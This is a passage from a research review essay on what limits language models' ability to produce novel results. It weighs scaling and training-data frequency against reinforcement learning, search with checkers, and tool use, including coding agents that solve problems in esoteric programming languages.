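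To compare the effect of size with the effect of frequency, one needs both in the same formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. They fitted this curve:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

Here q is the quality of the references, P is the model's size in billions of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Dividing 1.48 by 0.46 gives 3.2, so a tenfold increase in size improves recall as much as a 10^3.2-fold (roughly 1,600-fold) increase in the literature on the topic. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

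This is the best support for the claim that larger models need fewer exposures, but the estimate of how much size can substitute for frequency is rough. More works on a topic bring new facts to remember as well as repetitions of old ones. Newer, larger models also often had better training data, and the formula includes the benefit of that data in the effect of size. Size and frequency together explained only 60% of the variation.

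The gap was also still there in the largest open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the lower score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. (Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, so the extrapolation is only good for the order of magnitude.)

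### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can fail to recall a fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish this kind of failure from a failure to store the fact at all. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage or answer a question placed straight after it. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

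GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Most of the frequency effect came from recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones, but it recalled 85% of the stored popular facts and 63% of the stored unpopular ones. Letting it reason before answering cut the recall gap from 21 points to 12.5.

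This supports the case for reasoning training more than the case for scale. Calderon and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, conclude that future gains in factual accuracy "may rely less on scaling" and more on better use of what models have already stored.

Li's results can be reconciled with those of Calderon and colleagues if reasoning helps a model find a stored fact but can't supply a missing one. Across Li's 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, helped in only 18 pairs, and made no difference on the most obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it hadn't stored. Large models have stored most Wikipedia facts but not most of those in the most obscure tier.

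Some of the apparent ignorance also comes from caution. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in Li's fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes another loss that happens after pretraining. Many systems discard unlikely words when they generate text, and the correct word for a rare fact is often unlikely. In both cases, the model may have learned the fact even though it doesn't give the correct answer.

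### Methods learned from many documents

Solving an equation draws on the training text differently from recalling a date. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which documents mattered for each in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ideally one would remove a document, retrain the model and see how its answer changed, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate the result:

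influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here, θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L is its prediction error on the document. The gradient ∇f is the direction in which a small change in the parameters would most increase the answer's probability, and −∇L is the direction in which learning the document moves the parameters. H corrects for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A document scores highly if learning it makes the answer more likely.

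For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though the 5 million documents contained answers to many of the steps. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show a method. For each of the 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different.

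The scaling view depends on this pattern, because it means the numbers in a problem can be new while the method is common. However, these were school-level tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. Documents that helped with one kind of mathematics generally didn't help with another. The sample was also a small part of the training text, so it may have missed the most influential documents.

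Influence functions are also less precise than the formula suggests. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical feature or state a particular fact. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact. A highly ranked document may therefore share something else with the question, such as the layout of its steps. Ruis and colleagues found that layout explained some of their correlations, though they attributed most of them to the method.

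Training experiments give more direct evidence that methods carry over to new material. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers first trained models on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. These sequences contain no facts about the world, but starting with them improved later training on ordinary text, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that specific types of this data strengthen specific skills, so the benefit is not a general boost to reasoning.

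Experiments with grammar show that a model can learn a pattern that never occurs in its training text, although related material doesn't guarantee that it will. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. But when Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text, models learned how to use a word from direct examples and failed to infer it from indirect ones.

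Learning methods greatly widens the range of new problems that models can be expected to solve, but frequency still matters because some methods are rarer than others in the training data. A model can use a common method to solve a problem that nobody has seen, but it is more likely to fail when the problem needs a rare method.

### Practice at joining skills

Most hard problems need a combination of methods, and the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained almost never solved problems that needed one they hadn't seen. Later experiments had more success with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy worked examples.

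In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers trained models only on chains of exactly three operations, then tested them on single operations and on chains of up to eight. The accuracy of fine-tuned models fell rapidly as the chains grew longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 40% on average across the lengths tested, with a much larger advantage on unseen combinations. It also raised accuracy on single operations by 44%, although the models had never practised one alone, so they had evidently learned to separate the chains into individual operations.

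*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model solved 10% of unfamiliar skill combinations after fine-tuning on worked examples of combinations. It solved 37% when the researchers first taught it the component skills and then used reinforcement learning on combinations.

Training on individual steps does not seem to be enough to teach models to combine them. In one comparison in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on four-step chains only from about 5% to 15%, while training on three-step chains raised it much more. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in a task that required inserting items one after another into a data structure and keeping track of the result.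 Training on single insertions barely improved performance on long sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

Part of the trouble is that small errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step chain correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In these tasks, an early mistake also spoils everything after it. This is more a problem of reliability than of novelty, since it would also affect a familiar chain of the same length.

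The claim about combinations therefore holds with a condition attached, which is that models need practice at joining parts as well as the parts themselves. This is less of a restriction for large models than it sounds, because broad pretraining and reasoning training contain a great deal of such practice. But even the better small models failed on most new combinations in the Llama test, and in all of these experiments the researchers chose the operations and knew the right answers. (Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely is a dispute that belongs with the search view.)

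### What each gain costs

The main objection to the scaling view is about cost. It goes back to Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, who studied 34 models that label, retrieve or generate images. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of bird or aircraft, occurred in the training data, and found that performance followed a simple rule:

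performance = a + b log₁₀(frequency)

"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" found that the performance of multimodal models rises by about the same amount each time the number of training examples of a concept grows tenfold. It concluded that these models need "exponentially more data" for linear improvements. The pattern remained after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies of the test don't explain it.

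BLOOM's accuracy on trivia questions rose by about ten points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. Going from 10 documents to 100 takes 90 more, but the same gain starting from 1,000 takes 9,000 more. For most rare facts, nobody has written that many documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that largely the same facts are common or rare across separately collected datasets, so collecting more of the web doesn't help much either.

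Critics seldom mention that, under the same rule, the first few examples help the most. Ninety good documents would improve a model's performance on an obscure subject as much as 9,000 would on a well-known subject. A company that knows where its model is weak can write or commission those ninety. It can't do so for a problem nobody has solved, though it can supply more examples of methods that might help.

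Defenders of the scaling view reply that adding training examples is only one way to improve performance on rare material. Larger models need fewer examples, reasoning recovers facts that a model stored but couldn't recall directly, and retrieval lets it look up what it never learned. Kandpal and colleagues already considered retrieval more promising than larger models for rare facts, provided that the system finds the right document. Retrieval can also supply methods. The system in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) stores procedures from earlier solutions and looks up relevant ones while the model is reasoning. This improved the performance of several open models on mathematics, science and coding.

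The strength of this reply depends on whether it relies on model size or on reasoning and retrieval. Accuracy rises only logarithmically with size, since each gain of 16 points on Li's questions took a model ten times larger. A larger model gets more accuracy from the same number of repetitions, but the curve relating accuracy to frequency keeps its shape. Reasoning and retrieval do change the shape, because a model that can look up a fact doesn't need thousands of repetitions of it. That largely answers the objection for recorded facts. An unsolved problem has no answer to retrieve, so the model has to rely on methods and on its ability to combine them.

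The objection also rests on tests that mostly require the model to recognise or recall a particular thing. Science scores have risen steadily at a fixed model size, which suggests that the model size needed for a given level of reasoning has fallen in a way that the size needed for recall has not. Extending the logarithmic curve for recall to predict when models will stop solving new problems would confuse recall with reasoning.

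### Facts with no pattern behind them, and new concepts

Some facts will stay hard to learn however good a model's reasoning becomes. If a museum could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, the right year carries about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500), which general knowledge can't supply. Li cites estimates that a model can store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a trillion parameters could hold over 200 billion such dates if it stored nothing else, so lack of space can't be the whole problem. According to Badhe and colleagues, another cause is that later updates from more common material tend to overwrite the few that a rare fact gets. Retrieval is the obvious remedy, but this weakness could still hold back discovery when the missing piece of an argument is an obscure result that the model doesn't know to look for.

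A bigger gap in the case is the lack of evidence that models can form new concepts. In the composition experiments, the researchers supplied every operation and the model only had to combine them, so the experiments didn't test whether a model could come up with an operation it lacked. Branwen's argument doesn't fill this gap either, because training a model to predict existing text better rewards it for learning concepts people have already used, but doesn't directly reward it for inventing new ones.

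A defender can reply that most new concepts are new combinations of existing ones, so the evidence on composition applies to them too. But 1,000 known operations allow 10²⁴ possible chains of eight, and carrying out a chain is a different ability from identifying one worth trying.

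## The case that novelty depends on search and checking

Few of the 10²⁴ possible chains of eight operations are useful, so a person or a program has to search for them. On the search view, a model's bias towards familiar text affects how many candidates it has to produce, but a good checker can make up for a low success rate.

### Sutton's three steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for this view in a 2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he applied an old joke about research papers to AI that only imitates examples: the good parts aren't novel, and the novel parts aren't good. He said that when such output is good, the credit usually belongs to the source material. Discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means generating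 different options, testing them and keeping what works. Sutton sees the same process in evolution, planning and the scientific method. A language model supplies plenty of variation, but without evaluation a good new idea "flickers away and is lost".

The joke is too strong if taken literally. A model that has learned to calculate slopes can give the right slope for a line nobody has ever drawn, and that answer is both new and good. Sutton's better point is that where no learned rule settles the matter, a model may produce a good idea among a hundred bad ones and have no way to identify it.

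Sutton exempts systems that get outside feedback, such as AlphaGo, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code. The feedback can be whether a move improves the chance of winning or whether a program passes its tests.

The obvious reply is that most of the models people now use are also exempt from Sutton's criticism. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, calls reinforcement learning on correct final answers a standard way to train reasoning models. Programming agents also run their code and read the errors. If so, the criticism applies mainly to models that have only learned to continue text.

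That reply is mostly right, but it applies the exemption slightly too broadly. The Decoder describes the target as models that don't evaluate their own output when they run. Reasoning training checks a model's answers on problems with known solutions, but nothing outside the model checks its answer to a new question unless the harness provides a test. The Decoder also says it is an open question how far this kind of system can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

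Sutton separately objects that language models stop learning after training. The Dwarkesh Podcast summarises his position as a claim that no amount of scaling will let them learn on the job, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that they represent about a quarter of intelligence. But selective retention doesn't strictly require a model that keeps learning, because a system can keep its successful results in a file or a library of proofs without changing the model.

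### How a checker turns rarity into a cost

Suppose a model solves a familiar kind of problem on 10% of attempts, and a frequency effect lowers this to 0.1% on a rare kind. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make that chance 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is 29 attempts on the familiar problem and 2,995 on the rare one. With a perfect checker, the model's user sees only the right answers, and the frequency gap means only that the rare problem takes about a hundred times as many attempts. The extra compute may be trivial compared with the value of an important theorem. Without a checker, the user has 2,995 candidates, of which about three are right.

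Most checkers make mistakes. If a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction ε of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)ε)

| | Familiar problem (p = 10%) | Rare problem (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for a 95% chance of a right answer | 29 | 2,995 |
| Accepted answers that are right, perfect checker | 100% | 100% |
| Accepted answers that are right, ε = 1% | 92% | 9% |
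| Accepted answers that are right, ε = 0.01% | 99.9% | 91% |

A checker that is quite trustworthy on familiar problems is nearly useless on rare ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for wrong solutions that get into a model's training data, and notes that it doesn't include the number of attempts. Sampling more produces more accepted answers, but the same high proportion of them are wrong. On the rare problem, a system that stopped at the first accepted answer would make about 91 attempts on average and be wrong ten times out of eleven.

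Frequency effects therefore raise the required quality of checking as well as the number of attempts. To be as trustworthy on the rare problem as on the familiar one, the checker would have to accept wrong answers about 110 times less often. Proof assistants can meet that standard, so the case for the search view is strongest for machine-checked proofs. A single laboratory test often can't meet it, and repeating an imperfect test may not help much because the same error can recur.

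Errors can also accumulate in AI systems that build on their own results. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such systems, describes how accepting a false result influences what the system generates next, which produces more errors of the same kind. The analysis also implies that when checking takes far more resources than generating, the resources available for checking limit the rate of discovery.

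### Attempts that fail together

The figure of 2,995 holds only if attempts are independent, and attempts by one model share that model's misconceptions. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the model solves every problem one time in ten, or that it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case 29 attempts solve no more problems than one. Real sets of problems fall between these extremes. According to earlier work that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reviews, the share of problems that a model solves at least once grows roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, because success rates vary widely between problems. Majority voting and other ways of choosing an answer without a reliable checker level off well below that share. In programming, wrong programs that happen to pass the tests limit what repeated sampling can achieve, and the best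 number of attempts is often small.

Search can't help where the chance of success is zero. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but if a solution has a one-in-a-trillion chance on each attempt, it would take about three trillion attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it, so for most purposes search would never find it.

A checker that detects partial progress can improve those odds. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It would get the whole proof right about once in ten billion attempts. If a checker can confirm each step separately, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. But a valid step may not help complete the proof. Proof assistants check validity, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a valid step on an open problem is useful.

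### Facts seen once and the frontier of discovery

The calculations above take the chance of success as given. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, try to derive it from the training data, using a statistical idea that I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 were of species seen exactly once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen. In a training set, the equivalent of a species seen once is a "monofact", a fact that occurs exactly once.

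Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this estimate in 2024 to explain why language models state falsehoods. A well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true in the world that produced its data, gives unseen statements a total probability close to the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly everything new that the model produces is false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that these assumptions make discovery practically impossible for any learner.

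They therefore divide unseen statements into two regions. The frontier contains candidates that the training data make plausible, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Everything else is a vast region of statements with almost no chance of being true. Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier candidates that a model produces, weighted by how often it produces them. Then the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier is

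γ / (1 − γ)

A model with γ = ½ makes one discovery for every false statement, and a model with γ = 0.1 makes one for every nine. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this an exchange rate because a model can't make the discoveries without the falsehoods. A checker that accepts every truth and 1% of falsehoods would improve the second model's rate from one discovery per nine falsehoods to about eleven discoveries per falsehood, which is the 92% in the table.

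They then prove an upper and a lower bound on D, the expected probability that a statement from the model is a discovery:

D ≤ β (μ + C + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

D ≥ α (1 − ρ) (μ − C − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N))

Here μ is the monofact rate, the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents N. C is the model's calibration error, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. m is larger when truths outside the frontier are rarer. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If the model is well calibrated and the training set is large, the probability of discovery is between about α(1 − ρ) and about β times the monofact rate. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, between 1% and 10% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

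The lower bound depends mainly on the assumptions that a frontier exists (α above zero) and that the model aims at it (ρ below one), and it disappears if α is zero or ρ is one. So the theorems show how discovery depends on rare facts if the data already point to plausible candidates, but not that the data do so for any particular open problem. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate. The proofs also assume that training documents contain no false statements, that each contains one statement, and that the model doesn't give frontier candidates the same probabilities as facts it has seen.

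The definition of discovery is also restrictive. The set of possible statements is finite and fixed in advance, and a true statement must be one that the source of the training documents could have produced. This definition includes new combinations but excludes new concepts that need terms nobody has yet.

### Predicting new materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with different monofact rates. In the materials task, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. The model received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula. The models trained on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning. The training materials came from a November 2024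 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in its September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the exact formula for 21.3% of test materials when its training set had no monofacts, 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all were. Removing the crystal description lowered all the scores but barely changed the gain between no monofacts and all monofacts, which was 6.7 points instead of 6.5.

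In the genomics task, each model received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would produce specified changes in activity in three cell types. A training sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other. The models trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 that included reasoning. For both models, success again rose steadily with the monofact rate, whether they had one attempt or 16.

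Training sets with more monofacts usually contain more variety, so the researchers tested whether variety explained the gains. They built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements and varied only how many combinations occurred once. Success still rose with the number of monofacts. But after three or five passes through the same data, the relationship disappeared and calibration worsened at high monofact rates. This fits the theory, which depends on calibration.

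One result fits the theory less well. In the theory, more monofacts help because the model makes more statements that go beyond its data. That happened on held-out materials from the 2024 database, where discoveries and false statements increased together. But on the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the model's answers were already unseen formulas at every monofact rate, so the gain came from better guesses rather than more new ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two databases, which means the theorems don't cover the 2025 test. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the practical finding than for the theory's explanation of it.

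Models recall a fact poorly if they have seen it once, yet training on many such facts seems to help them predict others, apparently because they learn the underlying pattern. However, the effect is modest and comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The "discoveries" were also new only to the model, since a prediction succeeded only if it matched an existing record. Those records provided a perfect check, which a chemist looking for an unknown material wouldn't have.

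### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning moves search into training. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a checker marks them, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. The model then needs fewer attempts to solve a problem, but researchers disagree about whether it can also find solutions that it couldn't find before.

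Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the sceptical answer. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

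For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model solved, the researchers found at least one valid chain of reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its success. They concluded that current methods make existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions does add some. They called for better exploration and longer interaction with an environment, so they weren't claiming a permanent limit.

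The evidence that base models overtake trained ones at large k is weaker than the graphs suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested nine public models. Only one met a proper statistical standard for being ahead at small k and behind at large k, and it did so narrowly. None met it after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison, because base models ran out of space more often. On 1,060 new competition problems with generous limits, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, between 11 and 63 attempts, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

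Where the loss was real, it came from a few problems. Reinforcement learning improved results on most hard problems, but the model became stuck on a wrong answer for 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve. Training can have very different effects on problems of the same difficulty. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training, one model solved the first problem in 105 attempts and the second in none. If training lowers a success rate from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. Chen Yang also trained four models from one base and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

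Other work shows how training narrows the search. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter base model produced about 149 distinct solution paths per school mathematics problem in 256 attempts, while its trained version produced 22. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred word wherever the two models' top choices differed. Substituting only about 4% of the text recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training when the model had one attempt per problem. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the combined model kept more of the base model's variety.

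The broadest comparison also favours the sceptics. Shan Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from and separated three sources of improvement: finishing within the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. These newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5% held up as real gains when checked more closely. All 20 started from models that already wrote out long reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what the first round of such training adds.

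### Cases where training reaches further

The best counterexamples use tasks that are scarce in pretraining text. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because it had no successful attempts to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 more training steps, then improved suddenly until it solved all of them.

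Zero successes in 12,800 attempts doesn't prove that the chance of success was zero, because the result is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%. But a rise from that rate to 100% is more than a slight sharpening, and partial credit is a way to find solutions that simple resampling would probably miss.

In *AuXSpec* (2026), training still improved results when the models had many attempts at each problem. The trained 27-billion-parameter model, which writes formal descriptions of what programs should do, solved 96.3% of test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved.

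A controlled experiment explains much of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve given enough attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the models' range, improved pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The sceptical results mostly come from school and competition mathematics, which pretraining already covers well.

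The same experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems in a second setting, with the same logic but different wording and objects. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skills over to that setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

Whether such a threshold is a fixed limit depends on how much training is feasible. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and after two failures with the key it is better to try a hammer. The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed that switch. Nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned it when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when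 it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Reinforcement learning then made the rare move even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

The predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. One in ten runs learned the move with about 10 expected groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 move that none had learned before, almost exactly as predicted. For a move ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it.

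The earlier arithmetic for search also applies to training. With 16 attempts per group, getting 35 groups with at least one success would take about 43 groups at a success rate of 10% and about 2,200 at 0.1%. The figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and varies with the training method, so the totals for a large model could be quite different. But the experiment supports the search view's main claim that rarity increases the number of attempts needed for success without ruling it out, as long as the right move sometimes occurs and the checker recognises it.

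The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that on familiar mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, as Yue and colleagues argue. Their critics' view is better supported on unfamiliar tasks that the model can almost solve or can approach in stages. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new chains of reasoning from subtasks they can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems with no successful attempts need some outside structure before training can use them. Approaching an unsolved problem in stages requires someone to work out what the stages are.

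Sun and colleagues also tested a more radical kind of novelty. Their models learned to simulate bouncing balls and did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of features. They kept failing when a problem called for a different approach, such as recognizing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat forever. The researchers could still mark these answers with a program, but a new concept may come without any such test. A proof assistant could have confirmed Cantor's proofs about infinite collections, but it couldn't have shown that the definition behind them was worth having.

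## Do weaknesses on unfamiliar tasks survive when models can use tools?

Programming is a good way to distinguish the limits of a model from the limits of a system that combines the model with tools. Researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one, run the code to check the answer, and add tools one at a time. In 2026, one research group set the same problems in the same rare languages twice, first with little more than a prompt and then with a full set of tools. GPT-5.4 went from near-total failure to a nearly perfect score.

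### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The models had to solve them in "esoteric" programming languages, which have almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight commands, and most of them move along a row of memory cells or change the number in the current cell. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda builds every program from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the dialogue of a play.

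Sharma and Chopra estimated how common each language is by counting the projects tagged with it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Python had 684,596 projects, Brainfuck had 2,028 and Shakespeare had 11. By this measure, Python was roughly 340 to 62,000 times as common as the five obscure languages.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 6% of the problems in any one language, even with its documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. Letting models see what their programs did and revise them up to five times helped a little more. GPT-5.4 used this feedback to get the highest score in any of the obscure languages, 11% in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problems in Whitespace.

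These variants are rare, and performance on them collapses in large commercial models, not only in toy ones. This looks like the evidence needed to support the ceiling view.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run code as often as it liked, but could submit a program to the six hidden tests only three times per problem. After each submission it learned only how many tests the program had passed.

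| Agent (% solved) | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 11.3 |

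In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often avoided writing the language directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the prompt did not suggest it. Anyone who writes Brainfuck directly has to keep track of what each memory cell holds and where the pointer is, and one small edit can change all of it. A Python program can name the cells and reuse code that works.

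When the researchers forbade metaprogramming, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it generated Brainfuck with JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, and Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse only with Rust.

Combining the two papers gives a rough breakdown of where GPT-5.4's improvement in Brainfuck came from:

| What GPT-5.4 had | Problems solved (of 80) |
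|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | 2 |
| The same, with up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Files and unlimited runs, but no metaprogramming | 29 |
| Files, unlimited runs and metaprogramming | 79 |

The increase from 5 to 29 can't be attributed to tools alone, because the two studies differ in other ways too. The largest increase, from 29 to 79, comes from a single experiment.

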